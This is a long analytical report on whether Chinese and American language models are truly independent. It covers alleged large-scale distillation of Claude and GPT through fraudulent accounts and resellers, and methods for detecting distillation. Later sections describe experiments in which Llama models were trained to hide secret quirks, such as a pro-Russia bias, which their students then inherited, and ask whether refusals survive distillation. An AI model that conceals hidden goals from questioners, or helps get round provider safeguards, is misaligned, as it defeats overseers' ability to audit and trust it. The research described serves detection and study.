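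*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares the moral values expressed by ten American and ten Chinese models with those of people in both countries. Each model answered a questionnaire on moral values and the ethics section of the World Values Survey, in English and in Chinese. The instructions described the model as an American citizen, described it as a Chinese citizen, or gave no nationality. The human answers came from about 500 people in each country for the first questionnaire and more than 2,000 in each for the second. The paper reports that American values persist in the Chinese models.

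That is strong evidence against the idea that a Chinese company's model will hold Chinese values by default. It doesn't explain the result, which could come from a mostly English training corpus or from post-training on American models' answers. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it carries out tasks.

Asking a question in another language doesn't necessarily change the moral values a model applies either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined how models judge dilemmas in several languages. In English, Russian and Chinese, they were more likely to find an act permissible when the scenario stressed care or fairness, and less likely when it stressed loyalty, authority or sanctity. The models' decisions were only loosely related to the values of native speakers.

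Opinions about the Chinese state are an exception. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for passages that closely matched articles scripted by China's Publicity Department or distributed through Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political topics. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the dataset.

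Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2 extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. This is good evidence that training text can change a model's political judgments, though Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand and may have been unusually easy to influence.

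The same influence appears in American products. Waight and colleagues report that human judges, blindly comparing commercial models' answers about Chinese leaders and institutions, found the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on current models and found that every one was still more pro-government in Chinese. On this subject, an American model questioned in Chinese is a less independent check on a Chinese model than its maker's nationality suggests.

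A model's answers still depend on who developed it. When Messing compared nine current models' answers within each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. A larger share of Chinese text in pretraining could explain this, as could post-training under Chinese rules on what models may say, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

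## Evidence that Chinese labs trained on Western models' outputs

A Chinese company could pretrain a model on text that no American company has and still give it an American model's blind spots by later training it on that model's answers. The company can get those answers in three ways: it can pick up chatbot text posted on the web, even unintentionally; use public datasets that others generated with an American model; or collect answers directly from the American model, against the provider's terms. Most of the dispute is about the third, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from the US government or the American companies making the accusation.

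### Chatbot text on the web

People have posted ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, and web crawlers collect them. Zhipu and DeepSeek both filter machine-written pages out of parts of their pretraining data, which suggests such pages are not rare. No filter catches everything, so recent Chinese and Western models have almost certainly learned from some chatbot text, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

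The best-known evidence is that Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as ChatGPT or Claude in transcripts posted by users. This is weak evidence, because when an AI assistant introduces itself in text on the web, it is very often ChatGPT. A model trained on that text can call itself ChatGPT if post-training doesn't firmly teach it its own name, even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models.

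A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on Claude's outputs. US security agencies allege that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into operating as if it were a MiniMax product. If that worked, the answers MiniMax collected would have named MiniMax as the maker. A developer can also replace the names in collected answers before training.

### Public datasets and open models

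Once somebody publishes a dataset of a model's answers, others can train on it without dealing with the model's provider. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites two early American examples, Stanford's Alpaca and UC Berkeley's Vicuna, both of which learned from text produced with OpenAI's GPT models. Providers' terms have long forbidden customers from using outputs to build competing models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that US academics' worries about this rule faded during 2024 and that no provider acted against the smaller developers.

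Chinese companies probably use such datasets too, but most of them describe their data too vaguely for anyone to confirm it. They can also generate answers with American models whose weights are public. The US agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. Training on its answers is very different from opening fake accounts to query Claude, but the list doesn't separate the two. The difference matters for law and fairness, but much less for independence, because a model can pick up another model's mistakes whether or not its developer had permission to train on the answers.

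### The accusations of deliberate collection

The accusations began with DeepSeek. In early 2025, soon after its app reached the top of the iPhone charts, OpenAI said it had investigated DeepSeek and that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A year later, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. At about the same time, Google complained of a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, but it blamed companies and researchers in general, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

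Anthropic has alleged distillation on a much larger scale. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far, according to a Reuters report described in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

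In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies and gave new counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
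| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |

Anthropic accuses the seventh company, SenseTime, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The June and September figures for Alibaba probably cover some of the same traffic, so they shouldn't be added together.

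On 8 September, the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai company StepFun, and list American models that each one used. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

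On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and similar prompts from over 15,000 users in all. OpenAI could not establish that all these users belonged to one group, but it linked a core of the activity to people connected with Moonshot, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026).

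### What the companies allegedly used the answers for

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the Chinese companies got access through resellers and large networks of accounts with false identities or stolen payment details. Much of the effort allegedly went into obtaining Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic withholds or summarises. Full reasoning is more useful for training than an answer alone because the model being trained can learn the steps that lead to the answer.

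In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, besides copying Claude's answers, had Claude grade answers against a checklist to produce scores for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. If so, Claude helped write some of the evasive answers that people consider the clearest sign that a model is Chinese.

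Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, judge outputs, and score and filter training data. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu also allegedly collected solutions to security problems from another US company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. A model trained on those solutions and grades would be learning from two American companies' models.

Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did the same to some users of coding tools. If that's true, some customers who used these services to check Claude's work may have received Claude's answers, and researchers who compared Kimi with Claude through Moonshot's own service may have been comparing Claude with itself. Forwarding would also explain some cases in which a model presented as Kimi called itself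 Claude. Researchers can rule out forwarding in their own tests by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

### How well the accusations hold up

None of the accusers has published its logs. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. These are the right kinds of evidence, but outsiders cannot verify them.

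Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for the limits on chip exports to China that it has long supported. The government's advisory only partly provides independent support. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it includes MiniMax's one-day switch and the networks of tens of thousands of fake accounts, which Anthropic had already published in February. The agencies also name GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that information presumably came from elsewhere. Their claim that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns is weaker. SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also distinguishes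 awareness from direction.

A bigger problem is that the dates don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when the only models on that list available were GPT-4 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. The list makes sense only if "V3" and "R1" include later versions, such as V3.1 and V3.2. For the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, the list supports at most the charge that DeepSeek used GPT-4 models.

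Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts raise a similar difficulty:

- Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Yet the 151 million exchanges date from May to July, and Fudan University describes Qwen3.6 Plus as already popular in early April.
- DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place in July, after the preview of V4 in April.
- OpenAI saw the peak of the activity it links to Moonshot about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

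This means you can't use the counts to work out how much Claude or GPT text went into a particular model. It doesn't clear the companies, though, because they may have collected earlier data that nobody counted or been preparing later models.

The agencies and Anthropic don't fully agree on Kimi K3 either. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave it up. Anthropic's account of Moonshot is mostly about Opus.

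A little evidence comes from outside the dispute. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 continued reasoning in the style of Claude Opus 4.8 more readily than other models did. It found no practical sign that any model had memorised Claude's reasoning word for word. These results are consistent with distillation but don't prove it.

It seems very likely that several Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale in 2026. Several accusers would have to be badly wrong for this to be false. The exact counts and the claims about which model learned from which are much less certain.

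### Replies from the companies and Beijing

None of the six companies accused in the advisory immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot has denied that distillation was behind Kimi K3's gains, but this could be true even if the company had distilled another model.

The Chinese government rejects the allegations. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the White House's accusations groundless, Chen and Zhang report. In September, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". As reported, neither statement addresses the details of the allegations.

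Chinese commentators have argued their case more fully. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is standard across the industry and that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. He said this in June, three months before Anthropic accused SenseTime itself. The Fudan essay argues that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on specific tasks but can't replace advances in design and reinforcement learning. It also accuses the US of double standards, given the history of Alpaca and Vicuna.

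The complaint about double standards is partly justified. Engadget notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. But if everyone does it, as the defence claims, that is worse for a buyer who wants independent models, because American models would be linked to one another through training as well as to Chinese ones.

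### How much text this is

Suppose each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text. Then

151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens,

or about 0.3 trillion. That would be 0.8% of a pretraining corpus of 36 trillion tokens, slightly larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. For post-training it would be huge. Lambert says the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, a fifteenth as many.

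The 2,000 is a guess, but it can be checked against a project that reported its costs. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports spending $1,301 to have Claude Opus 5 write out its reasoning for 6,865 examples in materials science, and $361 for 6,000 in genomics. At $25 per million output tokens, those sums buy at most about 7,600 tokens per example in materials science and 2,400 in genomics, on average. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange when he worked through Anthropic's February figures, which seems high for a single answer but reasonable for a long coding session.

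| Tokens per exchange | Total from 151 million exchanges | Share of a 36-trillion-token corpus | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | 0.8% | 15 times |
| 7,600 | 1.1 trillion | 3% | 57 times |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 10% | 190 times |

Whatever length is assumed for each exchange, the amount that ended up in training is probably well below the total. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant, for example to develop its training infrastructure. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Developers also usually discard a lot of what they generate.

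Alibaba could easily afford 151 million exchanges. The materials examples cost about 19 cents each and the genomics ones about 6 cents. At those rates, the total would be between $9 million and $29 million, and resellers often charge less than the list price.

### How much it helps

The companies' alleged practice differs from distillation in the original sense. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%, and the student would learn both numbers. A customer querying Claude sees only the word it produces, so Lambert prefers to call the practice synthetic data.

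In February, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens through distillation, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. But he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and he doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in what Chinese companies can do in post-training. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, and finding out which data help takes work. Reinforcement learning also needs the student's own attempts at a task, which no teacher can supply.

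The September figures make part of this out of date. Anthropic now alleges about eighty times as many exchanges by DeepSeek as it did in February, in only two weeks, and more than nine times the entire February total by Alibaba alone. It also says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. But Lambert's point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on volume, and it's a good reason to doubt the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Even with generous assumptions, Claude's answers would be a small amount of text compared with a modern pretraining corpus, though they could still have a large effect on how the finished model writes code or plans a task.

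The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which are also the skills for which people most want a model from a second lineage. If these accounts are right, a Qwen model is a less independent reviewer of Claude's code than its separate ownership suggests. Qwen might be a more independent reviewer of Gemini's code, since the agencies name Claude models and GPT-5 as Alibaba's teacher models but no Gemini model. Adding more Chinese models may not help much, because if Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek all learned to program partly from Claude, a vote among the four could repeat Claude's mistakes.

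## What a model inherits from the model it was trained on

Four Chinese models that learned to program partly from Claude would repeat its mistakes only if mistakes pass from teacher to student along with the skill. A student learns the content of its teacher's answers, so if Claude gives a wrong date, a model trained on that answer may give the same one. It also learns from worked solutions how to approach a problem, such as which cases to check and when to stop checking. It picks up the teacher's style, and it learns to refuse requests if the training examples include refusals. A student can even acquire traits that are never mentioned in its training text, such as the teacher's favourite animal from solutions to maths problems.

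Some inherited traits matter much more than others. A shared dry sense of humour does no harm, but if two models skip the same security check, neither can catch the other's oversight. Much of the evidence is about style because style is the easiest trait to measure.

### Naming the developer from a single text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, collected 75 texts (25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds) from each of 34 models made by 11 companies. A few refusals reduced the total to 2,542. They gave the texts one at a time to five leading models and asked each to identify the exact model that wrote the text and its developer. These detectors had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did well. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol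 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text, so their answers are of little use.

Fable 5.2, the most accurate of the five, identified the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies, five of which are Chinese. It got almost none right for several of those eight companies' newest models.

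| Model that wrote the texts | Released | Texts for which Fable 5.2 named the right company |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September 2026 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 15% |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 0% |
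| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 7% |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | December 2025 | 92% |
| Grok 4.7 (US) | September 2026 | 5% |

The wrong answers followed a pattern. Each of the three good detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max, MiniMax M3 and the later M3.1 Flash to GPT, along with most texts by Grok 4.7, whose developer, xAI, is American. So a newer model's writing can resemble a rival's whether the model is Chinese or American.

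### Imitation or a lucky guess?

Desai and colleagues note that this pattern is consistent with the public accusations of distillation. But the pattern could also appear without distillation, because a detector that was not trained on Kimi K3's writing has to attribute it to another model, and Claude is a reasonable guess for good prose by an unknown model.

The dates fit quite well with the more mundane explanation that the detectors were guessing. Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max all came out later. Fable 5.2 also names the best-known developers too often. It was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI", compared with 79% when it named any of the eight smaller developers. The detectors also cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing for most of the open-model texts they attributed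 to Claude, which suggests that they were guessing.

But a recent release date can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.2 easily recognised GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which also came out after June. A new model seems to be recognisable if it writes like its predecessors. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web contains far more text by GPT than by Kimi, but it suggests that Kimi K3 writes differently from K2.6.

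The detectors' explanations are better evidence. Each detector had to list the features that led to its answer, with quotations. For texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three listed the same dry wit as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also listed Claude's habits of returning to the opening at the end and closing on a quotation, while Argon listed spaces around dashes and asides in brackets. They found these traits much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several of GPT's traits in the texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two MiniMax models, and few or none of Claude's.

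Attributing a text to Claude doesn't by itself lead a detector to report Claude's traits as justification. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the texts by Kimi K2, an older model, to Claude, and Argon attributed 93%. These rates are almost as high as for K3, but both detectors reported far fewer of Claude's traits in K2's texts than in K3's.

Desai and colleagues also used stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, which doesn't depend on whether a detector's training data covered a given model. They found the same shifts, even after removing the dense style that recent models from many companies share. Together, these checks make it likely that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 write somewhat like Claude.

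How they came to do so is less clear. Moonshot and Zhipu could have trained on Claude's answers directly, as Anthropic alleges, or used a public dataset of them. They could also have had Claude grade their models' writing during training, which would push the models toward writing that Claude rates highly. The test can't distinguish between these routes or show whether anyone broke Anthropic's terms.

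The results also don't match the allegations neatly. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting far more of Claude's answers than any other company, yet Qwen3.8 Max reads like GPT. Anthropic accused Moonshot of distillation two months before Kimi K2.6 came out, but Fable 5.2 still recognised most of that model's texts as Moonshot's. Prose style is evidently a poor measure of how much a company collected. This would make sense if the companies mainly wanted Claude's answers on code and reasoning, because a developer can train a model on one model's code and another's essays. None of the 2,542 texts is a program, so even Kimi K3's Claude-like prose is weak evidence of how it writes software.

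### Comparing a student with its predecessor

Researchers need students whose teachers they know to link a style to a teacher with confidence. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, on the outputs of five larger models. Measuring how similar a student's text was to each candidate teacher's identified the right teacher barely more often than chance. Sentence structure worked better. They reduced each text to grammatical categories, so that "the old red house" becomes article, adjective, adjective, noun, and counted the most common sequences of four. On seven datasets, these patterns identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Students therefore keep some of their teachers' sentence habits, but these don't identify a teacher reliably enough to support an accusation that one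 model was trained on another.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how well the student and the earlier model predict them. The score for a candidate is

score = L(earlier model) − L(student)

where L is the average negative log-likelihood per token (lower means better prediction). The candidate with the highest score is the likeliest teacher.

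Suppose the student's L is 0.9 on both Claude's answers and Gemini's. You couldn't choose between them from the student's L alone. But if the earlier model's L was 1.2 on Claude's answers and 1.0 on Gemini's, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the later training made Claude's answers more predictable by a larger amount than Gemini's. Without the comparison to the earlier model, the method mostly picks whichever teacher's text is easiest for any model to predict.

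Rawat and colleagues tested this on small models they had trained themselves, mostly on about a thousand answers each, and on seven published students of DeepSeek-R1. They tried to identify which candidate had taught each student, and also whether any of the candidates had, which is harder. For the second question, they removed the true teacher from the list half the time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

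| Question | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four candidates was the teacher? | 19 trained for the study | Right for all 19 |
| Which of ten candidates was the teacher? | 7 published students of DeepSeek-R1 | Right for all 7 |
| Was any candidate the teacher? (new student, familiar teacher) | 19 trained for the study | Right in 83% of cases |
| Was any candidate the teacher? (new teacher) | 19 trained for the study | Right in 61% of cases |
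| Was any candidate the teacher? (new student, familiar teacher) | 7 published students of DeepSeek-R1 | Right in 93% of cases |

Rawat and colleagues tested a student repeatedly during training and could identify its teacher after it had trained on just 32 examples. But their method needs the teacher's full reasoning. It failed for all seven published students when they gave it only R1's final answers.

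This is a serious problem for the disputed cases, because Anthropic withholds or summarises Claude's reasoning. Even if a Chinese company did obtain the full reasoning, as Anthropic alleges, an outside auditor would not have it for comparison. The student model's earlier version also needs to be reasonably free of the suspected teacher's influence. Kimi K2.6 is the obvious model to compare with K3, but if Moonshot had already trained K2.6 on Claude's answers, the comparison would show only what had been added since.

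Rawat and colleagues didn't test Kimi or GLM. They did try three models whose teachers are unknown, and they call the results preliminary:

- For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1, which came out between the preview of QwQ-32B and the final version.
- For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's preview of QwQ-32B ranked near the top.
- For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. The only earlier OpenAI model they could use was the very old GPT-2 XL, and all three models may have learned from o1.

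The use of special characters gives the second result some support. o1 and its successor o3 use them unusually often, student models that Rawat and colleagues trained on o1's answers learned to do the same, and DeepSeek-R1 shows signs of it too. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study, but neither fact explains a result that casts doubt on OpenAI's own GPT-OSS.

If even the first result is right, a buyer can't treat Alibaba and DeepSeek as independent sources, just as it can't treat a Chinese and an American company as independent. Each new link of this kind makes the others harder to trace, because a model trained on R1's outputs may have behaviors that R1 got from o1.

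### Traits that the training text never mentions

Unlike style, some traits pass from a teacher model to its student without leaving any sign that a reader could find in the training text. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) describes two sets of experiments that use the effect, carried out at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one set, a teacher with a hidden preference for owls, wolves or elephants solves maths problems. A student trained on the solutions gets better at maths and also becomes more likely to name the same animal when asked for its favourite.

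The other set concerns more complicated traits. The teachers were 14 versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers had given each one a secret quirk, such as a subtle bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained it not to admit the quirk. Prasanna and colleagues had each teacher answer ordinary chat questions and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.3-70B on those answers. They then asked teachers and students about themselves, using three instructions that encouraged openness to varying degrees. On average, the teachers admitted their quirks 4%, 7% and 22% of the time. The students' rates peaked at 16%, 40% and 65% during training.

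When Prasanna and colleagues removed every chat answer in which another model could detect the quirk, the students' confession rates didn't change significantly, which suggests the students weren't working out the quirk from examples. One teacher's quirk was to become steadily more peppy as a conversation went on. The training data contained only single replies, which can't show this quirk, but the students still admitted to it more than 80% of the time when asked directly. In a control experiment with an ordinary teacher, students almost never "confessed" to 12 of the 14 quirks, so the training procedure doesn't produce confessions by itself.

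These students had the same base model as their teachers. When Prasanna and colleagues used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the student, with identical data, most of the increase in confessions disappeared. This is probably because two copies of a model store the same trait in the same weights, so tiny biases in the teacher's word choices push the student's weights in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. In a model with different weights, the same biases would have a different effect, or none in particular.

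The smaller model may also be worse at describing itself, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of a different base. Still, both models are Llamas from the same company. If a hidden trait barely passes between them, it should pass even less easily from Claude to Kimi.

In the main experiments, each student learned from the teacher's 20 most likely next tokens at every step, with their probabilities, instead of only the token the teacher chose. Preliminary tests suggested that this strengthened the effect. Claude's customers don't get these probabilities, so a Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers has neither the shared base model nor the token probabilities that favour subliminal learning. Hidden traits are more likely to persist within a lineage, for example from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, or to spread when one company builds on another's published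 weights and also trains on that model's outputs.

A student model built on a different base model can still inherit some traits that readers don't notice. For example, a provider can plant a statistical mark by making its model slightly favour certain words, chosen with a secret key. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) found in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that students absorb such a mark even when the provider doesn't know what kind of model the student is. Nobody would spot the mark by reading, but any model can learn it because it is in the words themselves. The same presumably applies to a teacher's accidental habits, such as a preference for one programming library over a safer one.

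### Does safety training survive distillation?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a student model should learn those refusals only if its training data includes examples of them. A developer collecting solutions to programming problems would probably discard refusals because they contain no solution. The student could then learn many of Claude's abilities without learning to refuse the requests Claude refuses.

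The closest experimental evidence comes from the secret-keeping Llamas. Their original developers had trained them not to reveal their quirks, much as companies train a model to refuse certain requests. The student models picked up this secrecy less readily than knowledge of the quirks. For a few quirks, the students' confession rates first rose and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that these students learned the quirk quickly and began to hide it only later. If refusals are passed on in the same way, a short distillation would transfer less of them than a long one.

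This is only an analogy, since hiding a bias towards Russia isn't the same as refusing to help build a weapon. The Llama student models also started from a model that had its own safety training. A Chinese company that starts from its own base model has to add all its refusals itself, using either its own examples or another model's answers. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude's answers this way when it asked Claude for politically safe replies.

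If safety training does survive distillation poorly, comparing refusals could make models look more independent than they are. Kimi and Claude, for example, could refuse quite different requests even if they had learned the same habits of reasoning and programming.

### From shared style to shared dispositions

Kimi K3's Claude-like prose doesn't show that it shares Claude's dispositions. A student model can copy its teacher's jokes and punctuation without copying its willingness to cut corners, or copy the willingness without the style. The maths experiments show that a student can also gain skill while picking up less of its teacher's dispositions. When Prasanna and colleagues trained students on fewer distinct solutions, repeating each one more often to keep the total amount of training the same, the students kept their gains in maths but picked up much less of the teacher's preference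 for an animal.

Models with similar styles may also make similar errors, since Tieman and Markou found a modest link between similar character patterns and shared wrong answers. If so, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 might share more errors with Claude, and with each other, than earlier Kimi and GLM models did. But Tieman and Markou didn't study distillation.

A direct test would train one copy of a Chinese base model on Claude's answers and another on GPT's, then check whether each copy fails and misbehaves more like its own teacher. The 2026 experiments with the secret-keeping Llama models are a partial test. They involve real tendencies and known teachers, but the main students shared their teachers' base model, and the researchers implanted the tendencies and measured what the students said about themselves, not what they did.

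The best current guess is that a disposition passes from one lineage to another when it shows in ordinary answers. Flattery is a good candidate. The Llama trained to flatter did so in more than 80% of its training answers, and a student with any base model could learn to imitate that. If a model almost never displays a tendency, the student has nothing to imitate, and a different base model prevents most subliminal transmission. If so, training on Claude's answers would spread its everyday weaknesses in coding and reasoning more than any hidden willingness to deceive its overseers.

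## Disputes over borrowed weights and architectures

Hidden traits seem to pass most easily between models with the same base, so the closest link two models can have is through their weights. Critics have accused several developers of presenting other people's models as their own, which can mean reusing either a published design or published weights. A developer who reuses a design copies the plan of the network, such as the number of layers and how they connect, and then trains it from new random weights. Only continuing to train published weights makes the new model a descendant of the earlier one, because it starts with everything that model has learned. A developer might hide the source in either case, which is a separate matter of honesty and licensing.

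### Yi-34B and Llama3-V

In November 2023, a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, complained about Yi-34B, a model from Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI. The model had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two tensors (named blocks of weights) renamed. According to TechNode (2023), 01.AI replied that it had renamed them for experiments and forgotten to change them back, and it promised to restore Llama's names. The company denied trying to hide anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. Three months later, the New York Times reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data.

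EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, called this a misreading. The names are only labels that let other people's software find a model's parts, and the user wanted Yi to work with software written for Llama. Llama 2's design mostly combined published techniques, including one from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology for keeping track of word positions. Meta hadn't released its training data or code, so 01.AI had to assemble its own. The argument is convincing because renaming a tensor is not evidence about the numbers inside it. But EleutherAI argued from how developers normally work and didn't compare the two models' weights.

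American students have also been accused of copying a Chinese model. In May 2024, two students at Stanford and one at the University of Southern California released Llama3-V, an image-interpreting model that closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The best evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient texts that the MiniCPM team had scanned and annotated word by word. Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest's chief scientist, said the team had never published this data, yet Llama3-V could read the slips and even made the same mistakes as the Chinese model, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

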